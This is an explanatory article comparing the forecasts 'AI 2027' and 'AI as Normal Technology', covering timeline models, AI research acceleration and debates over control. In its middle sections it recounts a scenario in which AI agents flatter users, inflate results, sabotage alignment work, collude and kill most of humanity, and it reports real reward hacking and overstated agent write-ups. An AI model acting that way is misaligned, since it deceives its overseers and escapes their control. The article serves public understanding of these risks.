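# Joshua Rothman's "Two Paths for A.I.": AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology compared

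## What does "Two Paths for A.I." compare?

In "Two Paths for A.I.", a May 2025 column in The New Yorker, staff writer Joshua Rothman compares two documents about the future of artificial intelligence, both published in April 2025. "AI 2027" is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research, and by the end of 2027 they are far better than any human at every kind of thinking. "AI as Normal Technology" is an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society profoundly, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades and under human control. This account relies on published descriptions of the column, not on its text.

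AI 2027 uses *superintelligence* to mean AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which can then do the next round of research faster. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell traces this idea to I. J. Good, who reasoned that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and to Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and end the human era shortly afterwards.

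The two teams disagree about whether superintelligence is a usable idea. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call it incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) with an analogy to size. Whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on what one measures, but it would be silly to deny that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

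### The columnist

Rothman came to AI from the humanities. He was finishing a doctorate in English when the 2008 financial crisis froze academic hiring, he told Nieman Storyboard, a site about the craft of journalism. He joined The New Yorker in 2012 and became its ideas editor. According to a GoldLab Foundation biography, he now writes profiles of thinkers and a weekly column about intellectual life, Open Questions.

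In November 2023, Rothman published a 10,000-word profile of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades when most of his field thought them a dead end, and he left Google in 2023 to warn about what they had become. To prepare, Rothman read histories of AI, an oral history of neural networks and a textbook on deep learning, and took an online course in linear algebra. He then spent four days with Hinton on an island in Ontario's Georgian Bay. He told Scanlan that Hinton's alarm was one reason for the piece, but that its central question was whether artificial intelligence is a kind of real intelligence.

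By spring 2025, Rothman was already describing a fast and a slow future for AI. He discussed his just-published essay, "Are We Taking AI Seriously Enough?", on the New Yorker Radio Hour (WNYC Studios transcript, *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*). When the host, David Remnick, asked why he was so calm, Rothman answered that he was "pretty freaked out". In one scenario, he said, we live in a science fiction novel where AI learns to improve itself, the technology arrives within a year or two, and people have little chance to intervene. In the other, the technology "just takes a while", and people can weigh in, for example with laws that set boundaries AI should not cross.

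The speed of AI mattered to Rothman chiefly because it determined whether people would have time to act. His example was the mobile phone. Schools were only then, in 2025, debating whether to ban phones, and he took this as a sign that the public had been late to respond but could still make up its mind. He thought parents and teachers should say now what they did not want AI to do to schools.

### The two teams

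Kokotajlo made his name with "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that predicted year by year how AI would develop. He published it in August 2021, some fifteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could take the post for a slightly garbled history of the years since. Alexander also listed some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while Kokotajlo had predicted mid-2024; AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had forecast; and the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came.

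Alexander was by then a volunteer on Kokotajlo's new project, so his praise came from a colleague. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no reason to flatter Kokotajlo, also call the post's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They disagree with Alexander about the predictions of AI's effects on society, which they say mostly did not even point in the right direction. Kokotajlo conceded as much in a podcast with one of them. They take the post as evidence that technical progress is easier to foresee than its social consequences, a claim close to the center of their case against forecasting by scenario.

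OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022 as a governance researcher. The post had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there. He resigned in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would put safety ahead of speed. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, risking about $2 million in equity, which he later confirmed he had kept. He and other former employees then signed a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks without reprisal. He founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

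His three co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard master's student who forecasts the supply and use of AI chips. Alexander rewrote their material for general readers.

Narayanan and Kapoor came to the subject through debunking. Narayanan is a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor was his doctoral student when they wrote the essay. Their book "AI Snake Oil", published by Princeton University Press in 2024, is about what AI can and cannot do. Nature named it one of the ten best books of the year, according to Kapoor's curriculum vitae (2025). In *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*, Ethan Zuckerman (2025) writes that they are known for carefully distinguishing what AI is good at, such as generating persuasive if sometimes inaccurate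 text, from what it will probably remain bad at, such as predicting revolutions and other rare events.

The essay grew out of that book. A reviewer at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars write about recent work they admire, finds a rough form of the essay's argument about timing in the book's fifth chapter. The authors announced the essay on 15 April 2025, twelve days after AI 2027 came out, in the newsletter they have since renamed AI as Normal Technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay, and the authors are expanding it into a book of the same name.

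### A story and a worldview

AI 2027 is a narrative, with dates, that follows a leading American AI company and its Chinese rival. It has two endings, one in which humans lose control of AI and one in which they slow down in time. The story is based on numerical forecasts, including when AI will be able to automate its own research and how fast progress will be after that. FutureSearch, an outside forecasting firm, supplied independent estimates for some of these forecasts.

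"AI 2027" also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments responding to the arrival of powerful AI. According to the project, more than a dozen of these exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed the scenario, and it has run over 30 in total. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most sessions end with superintelligence, but whether the AI follows human intentions varies. In some games China invades Taiwan, and a few end in a world war.

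The team starts from April 2027 because it is the last point in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team regards the story after that date as one branch among many, and the varied endings of its games support that view. Alexander explained that by the day of publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the explosive phase of AI progress, the date he thought as likely to be too late as too early, had already moved to 2028. The title kept 2027 because it was still the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of the futures they considered possible.

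AI 2027 tells a dated story, so anyone can check month by month whether it is going wrong. The team also invited readers to help, offering $100 for any mistake they found, at least $250 for an argument that changed an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered no rival scenario and attached no probabilities to their view. They describe their essay as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", meaning a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and predictions that support one another. Their central claim is that benefits and harms come from people deploying AI, not from a laboratory developing it, so society has many opportunities to steer the outcome. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. They declined to make predictions for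 2035 or 2045, because they think such forecasting makes sense only to someone who already shares the AI 2027 picture. They add that their view is "as much a prescription as a prediction", since human choices could produce very different futures, including the one in AI 2027.

The Substack writer oliviahelens disputes this distinction in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, pointing out that Narayanan and Kapoor disclaim any proposition but then defend several. She has a point, and some of these propositions can be checked, such as their prediction that AI would not meaningfully beat trained human teams at forecasting elections and similar events. But their central causal claim is much harder to test than a set of dated predictions. They say that neither a disappointing AI model nor a sudden breakthrough should change a reader's mind about it, because they expect the effects on society to be gradual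 even if the technology advances quickly. This is consistent, but it means that most AI news has no bearing on their thesis, which a sceptic may fairly hold against it.

### The same pairing elsewhere

Others also compared the two documents. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the Substack writer dkalish, describes a debate on 6 May that had already set them against each other, with Kapoor arguing one side. On 3 June Zuckerman compared them in Prospect, a British magazine. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor on most points but objected to the word "normal", which suggested to him that AI behaves as understandably as earlier machines. His counterexample was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day that May, Grok had answered unrelated questions with debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

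The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, whom Farrell quotes, used the documents to represent "two different visions of how these next years will unfold". Klein then worried about what constant access to AI will do to children who grow up with it, which neither document quite covers. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* says the two differ on where progress happens. In AI 2027, superintelligence emerges in the relative isolation of a research laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor picture slow feedback between research and everyday use.

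Other writers wanted different terms altogether. The computer scientist Ben Recht, whom Farrell also quotes, criticized only Narayanan and Kapoor. He denied that AI is either "snake oil" or "normal technology", the labels in the titles of their book and their essay, and called these "ridiculous extremes that are palatable for clicks". Farrell looks for an alternative to both AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology. He proposes to treat AI as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, which also process information on a vast scale and change how people deal with one another. He insists that this is not a compromise between the two documents, since it starts from different premises.

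### Is there a middle position?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the idea that the two documents mark the ends of a spectrum, with sensible people somewhere in between. They say each is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and a reader who combines parts of both may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". So if their own account is wrong, they say, it will probably be wrong as a whole. They also deny being sceptics. "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity in its second sentence, and they place their expectations about jobs towards the aggressive end of what economists predict. They suggest that a reader looking for a moderate position may find that the normal technology view is already the middle ground.

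The warning against mixing the two views is right about some mixtures and too strong about others. Suppose someone believes that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 but that institutions will take decades to absorb it. The AI Futures Project argues that a superintelligence could itself help clear the obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Anyone who holds the mixed view has to explain why it could not. But Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader who shares their basic premises can accept one without the other. So, by their own account, a reader can consistently expect AI to spread slowly and still doubt that people can keep it under control as easily as Narayanan and Kapoor suppose.

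Differences over timelines fall mostly within the AI 2027 camp. The AI 2027 team disagreed among themselves by several years, and someone who moves the whole scenario to 2040 is no closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because the mechanism is the same.

The AI Futures Project is more relaxed about the pairing. "Circumstances seem to have cast us as foils", its members write, with Narayanan and Kapoor as the people who say AI will be slow and themselves as the people who say it will be fast. They call this description not quite right but "pretty close". The two teams have since written a joint essay about what they agree on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). But they still differ over where their disagreement lies. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss recursive self-improvement, because they think the main obstacles to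 powerful AI lie outside the systems and that better design can't remove them. The AI Futures Project considers recursive self-improvement the central issue. It expects the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do will no longer matter.

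## Why does AI 2027 expect superintelligence within years?

The self-improvement loop in *AI 2027* starts with programming. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI systems that speed up AI research, because automating more of that work puts it further ahead of its American competitors and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026, its engineers use Agent-1, a coding agent that needs little supervision, to improve their algorithms 50 per cent faster than they could without it. Agent-1 helps build Agent-2, which helps build Agent-3, and each new system does more of the research needed to build the next.

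In January 2027, Agent-2 designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts. But it only matches a below-average OpenBrain scientist at judging which experiments are worth running, a skill AI 2027 calls "research taste". So people still choose the direction, and each researcher now manages a team of AIs.

In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs. One is a training cycle in which the company lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies at once, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach such answers directly, and repeats the process with that model. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned this way. The method works most easily where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 models will judge less clear-cut work well enough to extend the method to that work.

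The other breakthrough changes how the AI reasons. The models of 2025 had to write out their reasoning as text, and each fragment of text carries only about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which can carry over a thousand times more. This makes it a more capable researcher, but people can't read the numbers, so OpenBrain loses its best way of seeing how Agent-3 reasons.

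Agent-3 is the story's *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the work of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, does the same for all the intellectual work of AI research. AI 2027's list of milestones dates it to August 2027, though the story introduces it under September. By November an AI is vastly better at AI research than the best human, and superintelligence arrives in December.

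### The arithmetic of the speed-up

The authors measure the loop with a *progress multiplier*: how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 10 |
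| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. AI also improves because companies use more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate in the scenario. Before automation, algorithms and computing power each supply about half of progress. In June 2027, the algorithmic half runs ten times faster and the other half doesn't change, so total progress is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the old rate. AI 2027 puts it at about 5.

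These multipliers are small compared with the amount of labor behind them. In March OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times faster, because experiments need computing power that extra programmers do not supply. AI 2027 therefore already makes a large allowance for bottlenecks inside the laboratory. A critic has to argue that the allowance should be even larger or, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the bottlenecks that matter are outside the laboratory.

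A high multiplier also can't last. The authors imagine that human researchers would halve the cost of training a given model every year and reach physical limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would halve the cost every 3.65 days but reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days.

AI 2027 dates the later milestones by estimating how long people alone would need to get from one to the next, then shortening the gap to allow for AI's help. Its authors think the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower than in the story, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

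### How the AI comes to have the wrong goals

OpenBrain wants its models to follow a written specification, which includes being honest. But nobody can determine a neural network's goals by looking inside it, so the trainers reward behavior that looks good to them or to the AIs that help them check. This encourages honesty about claims that are easy to verify, but when a claim is hard to verify, a convincing falsehood gets the same reward as the truth.

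In AI 2027, Agent-3 flatters its users and makes weak experimental results look stronger than they are. As training continues, the researchers catch it doing this less often, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. People need several days to check one day of its work. By September, OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, which is smarter and reasons in a form that Agent-3 can't follow.

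Agent-4 ends up with the drives that scored best in training, which are to succeed at tasks and to advance AI research. It treats its specification roughly as a chief executive treats annoying regulations, and it sets out to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team becomes suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, as if the unaltered model had been sabotaging the work.

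AI 2027 presents this as one hypothesis and says there is no consensus about what goals such systems would have. It cites a real case in which OpenAI's models cheated on the tests used to grade them and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. The case supports the claim that training rewards cheating, but is much weaker evidence that a model would hide a long-term plan from its makers. AI 2027 also concedes that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the outlook will be better.

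### The race and the two endings

China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and by September DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 until it knows more, but the team's evidence is circumstantial and the executives fear that a pause would let China take the lead. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company, and the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

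In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals, and both countries let AIs run robot factories and weapons because of the arms race. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal between the countries that is really a deal between the AIs. The AI they jointly create kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

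In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the private link between copies of Agent-4, questions them separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent model, Safer-1, which reasons in English. Progress slows, because Safer-1 multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 20, whereas Agent-4 had multiplied it by 70. To protect the American lead, the President makes other companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's supply from 20 to 50 per cent.

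This caution delays superintelligence by only four months, to April 2028. It is controlled by a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, some of whom have fantasised about taking over the world. AI 2027 presents this ending as the most likely way for people to keep control from that starting point, but does not recommend it as a plan.

### The story's date and the authors' forecasts

The story uses 2027, the authors' most likely year, but their medians were later because they also gave weight to a long spread of slower futures. Kapoor and colleagues report that, at publication, the median for strong AGI (AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper) was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By November 2025, the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

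In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project objects that some of them exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The later revisions are small compared with an earlier change described in the same post, when his median fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020.

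### The dispute over the timelines model

To forecast the superhuman coder, the team relied heavily on research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if AI can complete it at a given success rate. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a person years.

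In June 2025 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique mainly targeted a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability. The curve starts at a horizon of 15 minutes, which first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings therefore take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … months, which adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and would do so on the same date even if AI had started out able to do only a nanosecond of work.

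Any faster-than-exponential curve needs a good argument for its shape, and titotal found the team's arguments weak. METR's eleven data points could not show which curve was right, because two such curves fitted them about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal also found that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model, and that the team had calculated a date for AI to master a set of research engineering tasks but used its own guesses in the simulation instead.

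Lifland conceded the point about the graph, withdrew one of the arguments for the curve and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended adjusting the numbers by judgement, since there was no data on much of what mattered, and called the model the "least bad" available. Even without the disputed curve, he said, the model gave a more than 10 per cent chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027. A month later he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model among his reasons.

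Titotal made the stronger technical argument. The model expressed the forecasters' judgement in numbers, and its graphs made that judgement look more like measurement than it was. The judgement may still be right, and Lifland's 10 per cent would still be a serious matter. But the date depended on which curve the forecasters chose, and the evidence could not settle that choice.

### The forecasts move closer again

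Progress in coding then sped up, and the team began moving its forecasts earlier instead of later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new median forecasts for the arrival of the *Automated Coder*, an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The change came partly from new METR measurements and partly from impressions. Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

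In August 2026 the team graded its scenario and found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Its April figure was about 65 per cent, but the two grades are not strictly comparable because the team had since dropped some older predictions from the count. It judged the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, and the chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", less accurate. In the latter, China's leader nationalises AI research and begins to gather the country's computing power at one enormous site, but the team saw no sign of anything like this. The miss matters to the rest of the scenario because fear of a mobilised China is what stops OpenBrain from pausing.

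The August update also offered a simpler way to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. The team acknowledged that people disagreed strongly about how sharply the time horizon trend would bend upwards, and that this could change the forecast enormously, which is close to what titotal had argued. It now preferred to extrapolate the *coding speed-up*, the factor by which AI makes programmers at the leading companies faster. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2x. He assumed that its excess over 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20x. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

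The result depends little on the target. Raising it to 32x, the figure in the team's full model, adds less than four months. Today's speed-up matters more. If it is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is about 44 months. The doubling time matters just as much, and the evidence for it is poor. In surveys, Anthropic's employees put their speed-up at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months because the model the employees were using was ahead of the company's usual trend and colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

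He ran the full model in three ways, using the coding speed-up, company revenue and time horizons, and was somewhat more confident in the result because all three gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three himself.

### Has the loop started?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides much better evidence than staff surveys. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that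 AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The scenario's own arithmetic can be used to place this roughly on its calendar. If algorithms supply half of progress, total progress doubles when algorithms improve three times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2), and three is Agent-2's multiplier in January 2027. Counting only the 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI, the multiplier is 2.6. So Anthropic in October 2026 was about level with the scenario or a little ahead of it, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At METR's low figure of 1.3, however, the multiplier is at most 1.6, roughly the scenario's level in early 2026.

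There are other reasons for caution. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has doubled the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already passed an early warning threshold, although it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had crossed the doubling threshold too. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra's *AI is dramatically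 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Whether it compounds depends on whether AI can take over the parts of research that people still do, and the evidence on this point is less favorable to the scenario. In October the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups.

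The two findings are compatible because METR measured how much faster a company improves its models when people and AIs work together, while Epoch tested AIs working alone on a single invention. AI 2027 describes the same gap in January 2027, when Agent-2 is an excellent engineer with mediocre research taste. In the story, the gap closes within eight months because automated coding lets OpenBrain quickly build training exercises for the skills its AIs lack.

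Real models may be closing that gap too. Preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, put Anthropic's Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste. But P-Zero tested it on tasks with verifiable answers, and much of the judgement involved in choosing a line of research can't be verified that way. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

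## Why does AI as Normal Technology expect change over decades?

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI is speeding up AI research and still expect society to change slowly, because most of the delays they describe come after a model leaves the laboratory. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides technological change into four stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it can require new laws and new ways of organising work.

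Steve Newman explains in Second Thoughts that slow deployment also slows invention, because developers often have to see a product in use before they can make the next advance.

### What slows each stage

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that invention is probably slower than it looks. The number of machine learning papers published each year doubles in under two years, but researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. More papers may make this worse. Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more.

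Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more conditions and so collect better data. This process has taken more than two decades because safety limited how far companies could expand each round of driving. Also, much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and companies hesitate to share sensitive data, so developers may have to repeat the learning in every industry. Benchmark scores don't reflect this work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memory of the law, and preparing a legal filing has no single right answer to grade against.

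Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. "AI as Normal Technology" cites a survey from August 2024, when 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. That survey is now more than two years old and doesn't measure present use. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. But use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to one automatically, so a single product update removed what had looked like a barrier of habit.

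The main precedent for diffusion is electricity. The economic historian Paul A. David found that its benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. The new factories gave workers more autonomy, so owners also had to hire and train people differently.

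Safety concerns slow diffusion further in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes, and most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They illustrate the danger of more complex models with a sepsis prediction tool sold by the health records company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help catch a case early. The example is a good argument for caution, but it is weaker evidence that institutions are cautious, since hospitals used the tool with the flaw in it.

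### Do cautious or bold users set the pace?

Scott Alexander makes roughly this objection in his critique for the AI Futures Project. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative users of AI, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast it spreads. A hospital may take years to decide on a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He argues that general-purpose AI fits into existing work much as a human assistant would, so it doesn't need the kind of reorganisation that electric motors did.

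Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people confuse deployment, which makes a tool available, with diffusion, which depends on how long people use it and for what. A company can now deploy a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. They think AI seems to be spreading so fast because everyone then has to keep deciding whether to use it, even if the answer is usually no.

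They have the stronger argument about ordinary workers, because the number of people using AI is weak evidence of what those people do with it. But their figures don't address Alexander's other argument, that the AI 2027 scenario only needs the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. The companies face little regulation and already use their newest models in their own research, which average work hours across the economy would barely reflect.

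The military is a more serious gap. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude it because it involves classified capabilities and has dynamics that need a separate analysis. They compare international competition in civilian AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race as nuclear weapons did. A country that runs unsafe reactors mostly harms itself. Alexander replies that an account of arms races can't leave out armies, especially when the American military depends on models from civilian companies. He is right that this limits the argument, since rivalry between two states drives the plot of AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor have no developed answer to the military part of it.

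### Intelligence, power and control

AI as Normal Technology argues that even a very capable AI need not be dangerous, because intelligence differs from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but only people today have the knowledge and tools to alter the planet's climate. The paper treats AI as one more tool, so it compares AI with people who use AI, and it sees no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent.

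Narayanan and Kapoor then break the fear of losing control of AI into two steps. More capable AI may gain more power, and powerful AI may act against human interests. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step is hard to prevent, so they work on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, by limiting what AI systems can do in the world.

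"AI as Normal Technology" takes its methods for controlling AI largely from ordinary safety engineering. Organisations can audit a system before and during use, watch it for unusual behavior, restrict its access to what a task requires, and arrange for it to stop or for people to undo its actions when something goes wrong. The paper doesn't require a person to approve every decision, because it expects that this would waste most of the benefit of automation and that reviewers would end up approving everything anyway. It expects a growing share of human jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

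AI as Normal Technology also expects companies to want control over AI, because unreliable AI is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. In the essay's own counterexample, social media companies neglected the harms of their recommendation algorithms and did not suffer commercially, partly because it is so hard to trace a social harm to a product. Newman reduces the essay to a prediction that AI will not quickly depart from the pattern of past technologies and a choice to keep people in charge, though the social media case shows that companies can easily choose badly.

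Alexander agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is near human level, and notes that a mediocre version of them helps humanity survive in AI 2027. But he doubts they would hold against something much smarter. He compares the problem to espionage, where good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a rival state must also make sure that its own employees are loyal. The equivalent of that loyalty for AI is alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents implies that ordinary controls work only if people set them up correctly, which even a leading developer can fail to do.

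### What is a "speculative" risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the question. By contrast, when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, the number mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation won't remove much of that uncertainty.

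In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. AI as Normal Technology argues that such an AI would fail much easier tests first. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than give it more important work.

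This is a good answer to the danger of an AI that takes orders too literally, but it is less convincing about the danger in AI 2027, where an AI behaves well because people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to catch it lying, and put defenses outside the model. The two sides disagree about whether this works against a system more capable than its examiners.

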